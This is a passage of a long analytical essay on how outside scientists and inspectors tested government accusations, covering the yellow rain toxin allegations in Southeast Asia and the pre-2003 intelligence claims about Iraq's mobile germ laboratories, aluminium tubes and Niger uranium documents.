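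The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the attack was a mistake. It assumed for the purposes of the appeal that Idris's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and did not examine the soil or any other evidence. Griffith wrote that in refusing to call the attack mistaken, "we do not mean to imply that the contrary is true". In 2001 one member of the House of Representatives had introduced a bill to compensate the victims, and the House had also received a resolution that would have directed the claims court to investigate and report. Both died in committee. The United States never withdrew the accusation, and Sudan's government has continued to cite past American errors when answering newer charges.

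## Yellow rain in Southeast Asia, from 1981

Seventeen years before the Al-Shifa strike, the United States made another accusation based on one laboratory result, but in this case outside scientists eventually obtained and tested samples. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that his government had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The evidence contained three potent fungal poisons that he said did not occur naturally in the region. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying such weapons to its Communist allies in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them in Afghanistan. Because he alleged that the weapons had been used, not only that the capability existed, there should have been plenty of physical evidence to examine.

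Haig (1982), in *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*, presented the full accusation to Congress. He alleged that Lao and Vietnamese forces under Soviet supervision had used lethal chemical and toxin weapons in Laos since 1975, that Vietnamese forces had used them in Cambodia since 1978, and that Soviet troops had used nerve gas and other agents in Afghanistan since 1979. Most of the people who reported attacks in Laos were Hmong, a highland people from whom the CIA had recruited a secret army during the Vietnam War. In Cambodia they were mainly soldiers of the Khmer Rouge, the regime that Vietnam had overthrown. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, counts 260 reported attacks and at least 6,500 reported deaths in Laos by the end of 1981, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths reported in Cambodia. The Hmong most often described a yellow liquid that fell from aircraft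 like rain.

In 1980, before the toxin theory emerged, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the US Senate that someone had used chemical agents in Laos, and that the reported effects suggested a nerve agent, a riot-control agent and something unidentified. But the samples that refugees handed in tested negative for every known chemical weapon. Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in US Army medical intelligence, then noticed that the reported symptoms, such as blisters and bloody vomiting, resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of toxins that moulds produce on grain.

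### One leaf and stem

The physical evidence in Haig's speech was a single analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) traced the sample through declassified documents. In March 1981 a Thai army officer gave a US embassy official vegetation from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water and after passing through a place with a strange, perfume-like smell. The soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells. Henry Wilde, a State Department doctor who examined patients there, attributed their illness to malaria or other natural diseases, and possibly to battle fatigue. Haig's report to Congress nevertheless described the source as a village where people had died after an attack.

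The Army sent part of the vegetation to Watson with a note that mould was growing on it. That mould was a possible innocent source of any mould toxin in the sample. In July a contractor passed the leaf and stem to the laboratory of Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, who reported finding three trichothecenes in them. According to Tucker, Mirocha found none in vegetation from outside the alleged attack zone and argued that the mixture and concentrations could not be natural.

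Watson circulated the result in a secret message on 17 August. Two weeks later, the State Department asked her to prepare it for publication. She and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised" without a confirming test, but officials told them the news would come out anyway. *Chemical Warfare Attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1981), a memorandum to the Defense Secretary on the same day, mentions Haig's plan for a press release. On 3 September Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, advised Haig to keep the result from the press for now to secure "the maximum impact". Haig gave his speech ten days later, before a second laboratory had confirmed the result.

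### The larger series of tests

By 1983 Mirocha's laboratory had reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, found both trichothecenes and polyethylene glycol, a synthetic compound, in a yellow powder that an ABC News team had brought back from a refugee camp. The highest reading came from sample C-168-81, a yellow material that a plane had allegedly sprayed near Phu Bia, a mountain in Laos, in March 1981. Mirocha reported that it contained 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2 and 27 of another, DAS.

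Government laboratories could not reproduce these findings. The US Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory took until October 1982 to develop a method it considered reliable, a stricter version of the one used in Minnesota. It found no trichothecenes in its own portion of C-168-81, and neither did Porton Down, although both should have been able to detect a few parts per million. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that the Army laboratory tested a total of 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes in any of them. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood and urine, and Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either.

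In June 1982 the British government told the House of Lords that it believed someone had used chemical weapons in Southeast Asia, probably including fungal toxins. It did not disclose Porton Down's negative findings until May 1986. In the meantime, as Robinson and colleagues recount, internal US documents and press reports claimed that Britain was withholding results that confirmed the charge, to avoid upsetting the Soviet Union.

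Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. Tucker gives this argument some support. Most of the samples had gone untested for months and had never been sent to Mirocha's or Rosen's laboratory, and P.J. Hannan of the US Naval Research Laboratory found that trichothecenes can disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But such rapid decay would make Mirocha's results hard to explain, because his laboratory received C-168-81 seven months after the alleged attack and the first leaf about four months after the Thai officer had handed it over. Meselson and Robinson also point out that pure T-2 and DAS are stable, and that no experiment appears to show them breaking down under the conditions in which the Army and Porton Down kept the samples.

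Contamination is a more likely explanation for at least some of the positive results. Mirocha's laboratory had published more than 20 papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled the same compounds in much larger amounts. The Army and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every analysis to get reliable results.

Control samples could have exposed this problem, but Mirocha published little about them, and later accounts disagree. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal report of April 1987 by Richard Torian, a US military medical intelligence analyst, who listed toxins in 24 of 146 people identified as controls. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), state that every US control was negative and that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive. Because both accounts give a total of 146, the two groups may have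 been mixed up in one of them. If both counts are correct, the laboratory found toxins in 18% of alleged victims and 16% of controls. A positive result would then be only 1.08 times as likely in an alleged victim as in a control, so it would provide almost no evidence of an attack.

The blood samples were also probably taken too late to be evidence of an attack. Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2 and reported in 1988 that its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning only for the first six hours. Most Hmong refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks, because they first had to walk out of Laos. If their blood did contain toxin, it had probably come from something more recent, such as mouldy food.

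### Pollen and bees

Trichothecenes made up less than a few hundredths of a per cent of the yellow material even in the samples that tested positive. Nobody identified the rest for more than two years. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 yellow samples from Laos and Cambodia and found the same in every one.

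US officials concluded that the Soviet Union had added the pollen on purpose. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson said that the wet agent would poison people through the skin, and that the dried pollen would later carry toxin into their lungs. But the dried samples did not tend to become airborne dust.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, also doubted the official explanation and obtained samples from Australian and Canadian government scientists. He took them to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, who had received others from the US Army. Under an electron microscope she found pollen from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and the mixture differed from spot to spot, even on the same leaf. A weapon from a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague brought together 35 government and university experts,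 including Nowicke and officials who supported the charge. After the meeting they described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and he identified them as bee droppings. Later tests on Rosen's sample supported him. Its pollen grains were hollow shells, as they are after a bee has digested the contents.

The bee explanation did not yet account for the rain, since entomologists did not know whether tropical Asian honeybees ever defecated in large groups. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee expert Pongthep Akratanakul went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched great numbers of bees leave their nests and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within a few minutes. The bees flew too high for people below to see them easily. A US government team went out with Akratanakul the next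 month and saw similar showers, one of which fell on the team's doctor and interpreter. Akratanakul said he had never noticed the droppings before the controversy, so it is not surprising that villagers did not recognise them.

People had made the same mistake in China before the United States accused anyone. In 1976 showers of yellow drops fell in Jiangsu province, where residents called them "yellow rain" and some believed that aircraft had sprayed poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found local pollen in the drops and no unusual illness among the residents, and concluded that bees were responsible. Western investigators did not learn of the Chinese study until 1983. Tucker records the objection that bees live all over the region but people reported yellow rain only in war zones. The Chinese study answers this objection because Jiangsu was at peace.

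The US government did not accept the explanation. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* quotes a State Department spokesman, Alan Romberg, who complained of "unsupported speculation" that diverted attention from the real issues. The government's own team had already seen the showers by then, or would see them soon after.

### The same toxins in local plants and food

Haig had said that the toxins were not native to Southeast Asia, so finding them where nobody alleged an attack would remove an important part of his case. Canadian investigators found low levels of them in yellow spots from Ban Sa Tong, a Thai village near the Cambodian border. Residents had seen a high-flying aircraft in February 1982 but had not fallen seriously ill. The levels were similar to those that occur naturally in stored cereals around the world. A leaf from the village also carried a mould that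 produced trichothecenes.

The Canadians then tested blood from 270 people in Thailand and found trichothecenes in five who had neither claimed exposure nor been near an alleged attack. In April 1987 Porton Down scientists reported natural trichothecenes in Thai food crops. Watson objected to some of this evidence, telling Tucker that the Canadian blood came from soldiers in Bangkok who ate refrigerated food, on which moulds could make T-2. She also said that only one of 13 Thai strains of the mould had produced trichothecenes in the laboratory, at much lower levels than in the yellow rain samples. If she was right, food may not explain the highest readings, but the toxins still occur in the region.

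### What the refugees had seen

Until late 1983, almost all interviewers spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed an attack. A US Army medical team that visited the Thai camps in October 1979 let Hmong interpreters choose the witnesses and began its questionnaire with questions about their health "prior to this incident". Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps run by former officers of the Hmong army, and many refugees hoped that cooperating would help them gain asylum. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist who worked with Meselson, reviewed the records of 217 interviews. Only five people described all the symptoms listed as typical in Haig's report, and only 8% mentioned bloody vomiting.

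In November 1983 a joint team from the US Defense and State departments began to check the earlier testimony. The team interviewed some of the original witnesses again and questioned other people who had been in the same places. One Hmong man had said he saw six people die "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have seen this while he was fighting in a distant jungle, he said others had told him about it. Another described gas attacks in front of a group but denied them when the interviewer took him aside. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the slopes of Phu Bia, where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, said he had never experienced an attack or seen evidence of one.

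The team reported that the Hmong measured time by seasons, not calendar dates, and that members of three families from the same village could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months, although earlier interviewers had recorded exact days. It did not conclude that the refugees were lying. The team also investigated 36 suspected chemical attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical confirmation of any. Its doctors attributed the injuries they examined to causes such as explosions, smoke, heat and exhaustion. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information on yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support a conclusion, but the government did not publish this.

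Other witnesses gave the charge little support. Haig's report relied on a Lao pilot who had fired rockets that he "surmised" were poisonous. A US Air Force pilot had already re-interviewed him and concluded that the rockets probably contained small metal darts. Merle Pribbenow, a retired CIA officer, wrote in 2006 that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese prisoners and defectors he and his colleagues had interviewed knew anything about such weapons. Refugees handed over dozens of yellow samples, but nobody recovered an authenticated chemical munition.

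### Why the UN experts reached no conclusion

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted by 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to investigate the allegations. The experts, led by the Egyptian general Ezmat Ezz, could not enter Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan because their governments refused to cooperate. They went to refugee areas in Thailand and Pakistan instead, and could not collect samples or search for munitions at any alleged attack site. Their first report, in 1981, was inconclusive, and the Assembly gave them another year.

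The US State Department's *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982) reproduces the UN experts' final conclusions. The experts met most of the alleged victims too long after the event to find distinctive signs of chemical injury. Two Hmong refugees said that yellow powder had fallen on them only two weeks earlier, but their skin complaint was a fungal infection at least three months old. Their blood contained no detectable trichothecenes, but this is weak evidence against exposure, because the test could miss anything below 10 to 100 parts per billion and some of the positive results from Minnesota were only a few parts per billion. One refugee handed over a toxic substance, carbofuran mixed with sand, but it was probably a commercial product.

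The experts found Mirocha's and Rosen's methods adequate and thought the polyethylene glycol in the yellow powder was significant. But they could not verify where the powder had come from, or tell whether toxins in blood came from an attack or from natural exposure. They concluded that the allegations were unproven but that they "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" for some sort of toxic chemical in some instances. They wrote this before Seeley suggested bees as the source, and before Porton Down and the Army laboratory published their negative results.

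### The later case for an attack

Rebecca Katz, a health policy researcher who also consulted for the State Department, and Burton Singer of Princeton University made the fullest later argument that chemical attacks took place. They used 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents and interviews with 48 people. They divided the evidence into 12 blocks, such as medical records and toxin tests, and rated each for reliability and for how strongly it supported three explanations. Each pair of ratings gave a score between 0 and 10. The average was 7.64 for intentional attacks, 5.42 for natural events and 3 for fabrication. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemical or toxin weapons, but could not identify the substance, the perpetrators or their intent.

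There are some good arguments against treating bees as a complete explanation. Many refugees described smoke or powder of other colours, and a quarter of the reported attacks involved no aircraft. Some of the environmental samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen. Bees also cannot explain the 69 attacks reported in Afghanistan, or why people died. Katz and Singer found that between 1979 and 1982 refugee reports matched known battles and flights more than 60% of the time.

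Meselson and Robinson answer that the Hmong and Khmer were living through a war, and that disease, explosives, phosphorus and tear gas could account for their injuries without any secret weapon. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random date and place in the same war would also have matched, and it depends on dates that the witnesses may not have known. Katz and Singer consider testimony from before 1983 more reliable, because refugees later learned that claiming to be a victim could benefit them. But the joint team's re-interviews cast doubt on the earlier testimony too.

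A more basic problem is that the scoring method counts the same testimony several times. Its average includes separate scores for the attack data, the Hmong interviews and the comparison of claims between countries, all of which depend heavily on what refugees said. Katz and Singer also rated the toxin tests as highly reliable, although they acknowledged that custody records were missing and that there were too few human controls. They had tested the method on an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*, all of which have known solutions. To their credit, they published their ratings so that others could change them, and admitted that their own bias could have affected the result.

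The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Katz (2006) wrote to Meselson, in an email titled *BW Attribution Project*, that she believed some kind of chemical or biological event had occurred, "even if not T2", and that many of the lessons for investigators were the same either way. Her claim is much weaker than Haig's and harder to disprove. Tucker, who considered the matter unresolved, suggested an unknown incapacitating agent, citing a 1969 Pentagon memorandum about four incidents in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong forces appeared to have used one against American troops.

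Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended going public, arguing that waiting for scientific proof would have endangered thousands of people. As with Al-Shifa, the danger justified voicing a suspicion but not presenting it as proven. In 1994, three scientists at a US Army research centre called the affair "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation".

### What outside scientists could test

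Outsiders made the most progress on the yellow spots because they needed very little from the US government to study them. Refugees had given samples to officials from several countries, and some of those officials shared them. A pollen specialist with an electron microscope could examine a spot without a security clearance or a visit to Laos. The bee explanation also led to predictions that others, including supporters of the charge, could check. It is now about as well established as an explanation of this kind can be.

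The interviews and toxin tests took longer to assess because the records were secret. The public did not learn what the joint team had found until Meselson and others obtained embassy telegrams and laboratory documents under the US Freedom of Information Act, starting in 1986. Readers can now look up the telegrams by number in the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain Telegrams Cited in Meselson-Robinson 2008*. Meselson and Robinson still could not establish whether Torian's count of contaminated controls was correct, and they called for a forensic audit of the original records.

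Investigators had little access to Afghanistan. The public physical evidence for toxins there was a Soviet gas mask from near Kabul, on which the United States said it had detected T-2. The Congressional Research Service (1983) noted that Soviet troops had masks and decontamination equipment, but an army may carry these for its own protection. The joint team spent two weeks in Pakistan in 1985 but could not reach a scientific conclusion. At his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director, Robert Gates said, without elaborating, that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false.

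Pollen analysis could not rule out a separate attack with another chemical in a village that no investigator reached. US officials said that secret intelligence supported the charge, but outsiders could not examine that intelligence. Katz and Singer report that the samples from the US investigation no longer exist, so chemists cannot repeat the disputed toxin tests with better instruments.

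## Iraq's alleged weapons, 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors in Iraq could go almost anywhere, unlike the UN experts on yellow rain two decades earlier, who never reached the sites of the alleged attacks. The inspectors checked American accusations in person while US officials were still making them.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for policymakers. They had "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the United States and its allies invaded on 19 March.

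After the invasion, the Defense Secretary and the CIA director set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*. The group found no substantial stockpiles and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, though it thought Saddam Hussein intended to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended. In February 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq draws on full access to the agencies' documents and traces three of the claims from their sources to the point where they were discredited: mobile germ laboratories, aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, and a uranium purchase from Niger.

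### The inspections and the intelligence behind them

UN inspectors had worked in Iraq from 1991 until 1998, when Saddam Hussein blocked their work. They returned on 27 November 2002. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. A new UN body, UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. By the time the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA had carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

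In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council on 7 March that his teams were making unannounced visits all over Iraq with far less trouble than their predecessors had in the 1990s, perhaps because of outside pressure on the country. But only ten of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked to interview in private had accepted its terms.

The inspectors also depended on what governments told them. *The Sharing of Information*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, describes a US list of about 550 suspect sites. The CIA selected the 148 where it thought inspectors were most likely to find something, and ranked 37 as high priority and 68 as medium, with a few sites counted twice. On 6 March 2003, CIA director George Tenet wrote that the inspectors had received detailed information on all the high- and medium-value sites. Condoleezza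 Rice, the national security adviser, gave Senator Carl Levin the same assurance that day. In February 2004, Levin told the Senate, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record (2004), that after a year of resistance the CIA had acknowledged that it had not shared 21 of the 105 sites.

In June 2003 Blix reported that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, and no significant quantities of banned items, during its inspections. This finding covers the sites suggested by US intelligence that UNMOVIC had visited, but not any that it had yet to reach. In March he had told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

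The inspectors enforced the limit on missile range. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missiles and argued that their range was legal, but a panel of outside experts calculated that it was not. By 7 March 2003, Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UN supervision. This is little evidence of how well the inspectors could find hidden weapons, because Iraq had declared the missiles itself.

### The mobile laboratories

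The claim about germ laboratories on trucks came from an Iraqi chemical engineer who flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. US intelligence called him Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001 and passed summaries to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he described seven production units at six locations and said that three had begun making germs.

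The Germans would not let American officers question him. The DIA still circulated almost 100 reports of what he had said without trying to check his background, because it considered its role to be only passing the reports on.

Accounts differ on what Curveball claimed. Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians. The WMD Commission also describes Curveball as claiming to have been there. But the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* quotes German officials as saying that he had only heard rumours of an accident, had worked at just one of the sites, and had never seen anyone produce germs. These officials spoke anonymously after the story had collapsed, and they had a motive to blame Washington. But the reports were translated from Arabic and English into German and then back into English,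 so some of the detail may well have changed.

Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war. A doctor working with the CIA met him in May 2000 to take a blood sample and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA operations in Europe, asked a German intelligence officer over lunch for access to Curveball. Drumheller said the officer replied that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and was probably making things up, and warned that Germany would deny this officially.

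The inspectors reached Curveball's alleged workplace on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. It was a warehouse at Djerf al Nadaf, in an industrial area southeast of Baghdad. The doors were locked, so Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist, crawled in through a metal flap and climbed over a heap of corn. He scraped residue from two cracks in the floor and two holes in the wall, and took a fifth sample from a shower basin outside. He tested the samples that afternoon for the DNA of bacteria and viruses, and all five were negative.

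The building was better evidence than the five samples, which were taken more than four years after the alleged accident and could not prove that nobody had ever handled germs there. Curveball had said that trucks could enter at either end, but a British inspector found no garage doors, and a solid wall six feet high surrounded most of the warehouse. Satellite photographs from 1997, the year Curveball said he had helped assemble a truck there, already showed the wall. CIA analysts had known about the photographs since 2001 and had speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites.

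UN teams also searched the other sites he had named. They probably went back to Djerf al Nadaf, since an IAEA press statement (2003) lists an inspection of the seed company there on 28 February. On 7 March Blix told the Council that his teams had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but had found no evidence of banned activity.

After the war, a team led by a CIA analyst who had believed Curveball found Curveball's personnel file in Baghdad. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, at the time he claimed to have started work on the trucks, and travel records later showed he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agency withdrew all reports based on his account. The Survey Group also examined two trailers that the CIA and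 DIA had publicly identified as germ laboratories in May 2003, and concluded that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

### The aluminium tubes

Although nobody could question Curveball, anyone with access to the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy could measure them. US intelligence learned of the attempt in March 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. CIA analysts believed that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. In the October 2002 estimate, most agencies called the attempted purchase "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

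Nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for an 81-millimetre rocket, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The tubes' alloy and dimensions, including wall thickness, exactly matched those of a rocket that Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. The Energy Department had published the measurements in August 2001. Yet the CIA drew much of its confidence from the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who called use in rockets "highly unlikely" without knowing the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket.

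The tubes were also poor material for centrifuges. Tests at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory indicated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines with such narrow rotors to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 a tube for a less precise version, which was more than the price of up to $17.50 that the estimate presented as suspiciously high.

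All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many CIA and DIA analysts took this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. Comparing the tubes with the Italian Medusa rocket, which Iraq had copied, would have tested whether they were for rockets instead. When a CIA officer proposed obtaining the rocket's specifications in September 2002, the agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

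In *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, Kelley, who was the IAEA team's deputy for analysis, recalls that the inspectors taught themselves about small rockets and obtained Iraq's purchasing records, factory and test data, and access to military stocks. The IAEA (2003) announced on 13 February that they had also interviewed a senior Iraqi engineer in private that day. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that he had no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges. The report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, reproduces this conclusion.

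Kelley also reports that a leaked CIA message showed the agency was "completely aware" that the tubes matched the Medusa. However, the WMD Commission found that the CIA did not obtain the Medusa's specifications until well after the invasion. Perhaps the agency knew of the resemblance without checking it, which would be less damning than Kelley's version but hard to defend.

The Survey Group agreed with the inspectors, though it was not obvious why Iraq wanted such precise tubes. Iraq had built the same rocket with less precise ones, and just before the war it was accepting lower-quality local tubes while still seeking better ones abroad. The group attributed the demand for precision mostly to bureaucracy and to engineers who tightened the specifications to satisfy a demanding boss. The Energy Department similarly told the Senate Intelligence Committee that inexperienced engineers often specify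 more precision than they need when they copy a design.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about Iraq and Niger, a West African uranium producer. One contained the purported verbatim text of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium concentrate, known as yellowcake. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to ask about it. Both sides of the dispute could cite what he learned. A former prime minister said he knew of no such contract, but also that Iraqi visitors had proposed "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean yellowcake sales.

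On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers describing the alleged sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that they were authentic and warned the other agencies that month. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies until several months later. They had still not authenticated the papers when Bush said in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

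The IAEA received the documents in February, and by Kelley's account its team leader needed only hours to show that they were crude forgeries. The letterheads were wrong, the signatures were false, and officials had the wrong titles. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. Many of these errors could be found with a calendar and some knowledge of Niger's government, without secret intelligence.

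Iraq could still have looked for uranium even though the contract was forged, and ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA would follow up any further evidence, but none emerged. The Survey Group found only one offer of uranium to Iraq since 1991. A Ugandan businessman made it to the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi, which turned him down because of the sanctions.

### How one informant became several sources

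The October 2002 estimate cited multiple sources for its claims about mobile laboratories. The WMD Commission found that almost all the information came from Curveball, and that three other people had provided one report each. One of them, another asylum seeker, recanted in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it appeared in both the estimate and Powell's speech. The commission's discussion of the third person is classified, but the Los Angeles Times reported that all three were frauds.

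Repetition helped make the claims convincing. A hundred reports from one man are a single piece of evidence, but policymakers saw a stream of them, some condensed into short articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing. The commission thought that such a stream makes a claim seem confirmed even when every report comes from the same source.

The estimate also misled readers by describing Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered credible, apparently meaning only that the trucks he described were technically plausible. American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked, which showed that such a laboratory could be built but not that anyone had built one. Analysts had also confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed, but he could have learned about those from public sources. A CIA operations officer raised this objection with the analyst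 who knew the case best at a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, but the analyst's view prevailed.

Almost everyone assumed that someone else had checked Curveball's story. The DIA left analysts to decide whether he was telling the truth, and they mainly considered whether his story made sense. Drumheller at first thought the German warning was unimportant because he could not imagine that the case depended on one man. German officials said that American colleagues had repeatedly told them there were three or four other sources. One German official watched Powell's speech on television and assumed the Americans must have much more evidence.

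Powell had spent several days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings but did not realise that the passage under discussion came from the man the notice was about.

Drumheller later said he had told the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. McLaughlin did not remember this, and Tenet denied hearing of any such concern before the war. The commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that anyone passed them on to Powell.

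### Why the negative findings did not stop the war

It is hard to prove that a country has no banned weapons, and Iraq had made it harder by destroying its biological and chemical stocks in 1991 without UN supervision. It also could not or would not produce full records. Blix told the Council that even if scientists measured how much anthrax Iraq had poured into the ground at one site, they would still have to establish how much it had made. He expected the remaining work to take months, even with full Iraqi cooperation. In June 2003, UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported his warning against assuming that a weapon exists "just because it is unaccounted for".

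The legal question also covered Iraq's cooperation, which Security Council Resolution 1441 required to be immediate, unconditional and active. Blix would not describe Iraq's recent efforts as immediate, and some Council members argued that Iraq was complying only because it faced an invasion. A government could therefore accept every inspection result and still hold that Iraq had broken the resolution.

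These difficulties explain why the inspectors could not declare Iraq free of weapons, but not why the three claims were treated as they were, since each was specific enough to test. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has mobile laboratories and thinks a nationwide search would miss them 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the analyst should still be about 88% sure. Now suppose the analyst is 90% sure of Curveball's story, and would have a 5% chance of finding a wall across the trucks' route if the story is true and a 50% chance if he made it up. Finding the wall should reduce the analyst's confidence to about 47%.

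Iraq's past deceptions gave analysts a reason to start with a high estimate of the probability that it was hiding weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a nuclear programme much larger than any intelligence service had suspected. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced about 30,000 litres of biological agents. The WMD Commission rightly considered it reasonable to suspect Iraq of hiding weapons again.

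Analysts made the mistake of using the same history a second time, to explain away each new piece of contrary evidence. They dismissed the rocket explanation for the tubes as a cover story and the wall as a possible trick. A CIA memorandum said that years of fruitless UN searches indicated that the mobile laboratories were "well hidden". If finding a laboratory and failing to find one both support the accusation, no inspection can count against it. Powell's evidence that Iraq had cleaned up sites before inspections had a similar weakness. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Council on 14 February that this evidence could be interpreted differently.

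Some officials also appear to have stopped looking for reasons to change course. When the doctor who had met Curveball raised his concerns again on the eve of Powell's speech, his supervisor replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said. The supervisor later said this was only his own opinion. Kelley recalls a contact at the US mission in Vienna advising him to stop sending findings to Washington because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". Kelley is defending his own team's work, but the results support him on the nuclear claims.

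### Reviewers inside and outside the government

Each of the three claims had well-informed critics inside the US government before the war. The Energy Department questioned the claim about the tubes, the State Department questioned the tubes and the Niger papers, and CIA operations officers questioned Curveball. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency to reject the conclusion that Iraq had rebuilt its nuclear programme. But these critics had to persuade the agencies whose judgments they were questioning, and the public could hardly tell they existed. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the version of the estimate released in October 2002 mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes.

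The Energy Department's position also shows that expertise does not guarantee independence. The department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but still agreed that one existed, partly because of the reports about Niger. Its analyst told the commission that nobody had applied political pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that the programme existed. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any agency's judgments. That may be true of direct orders, but the analyst's remark suggests that officials could adjust their conclusions without them.

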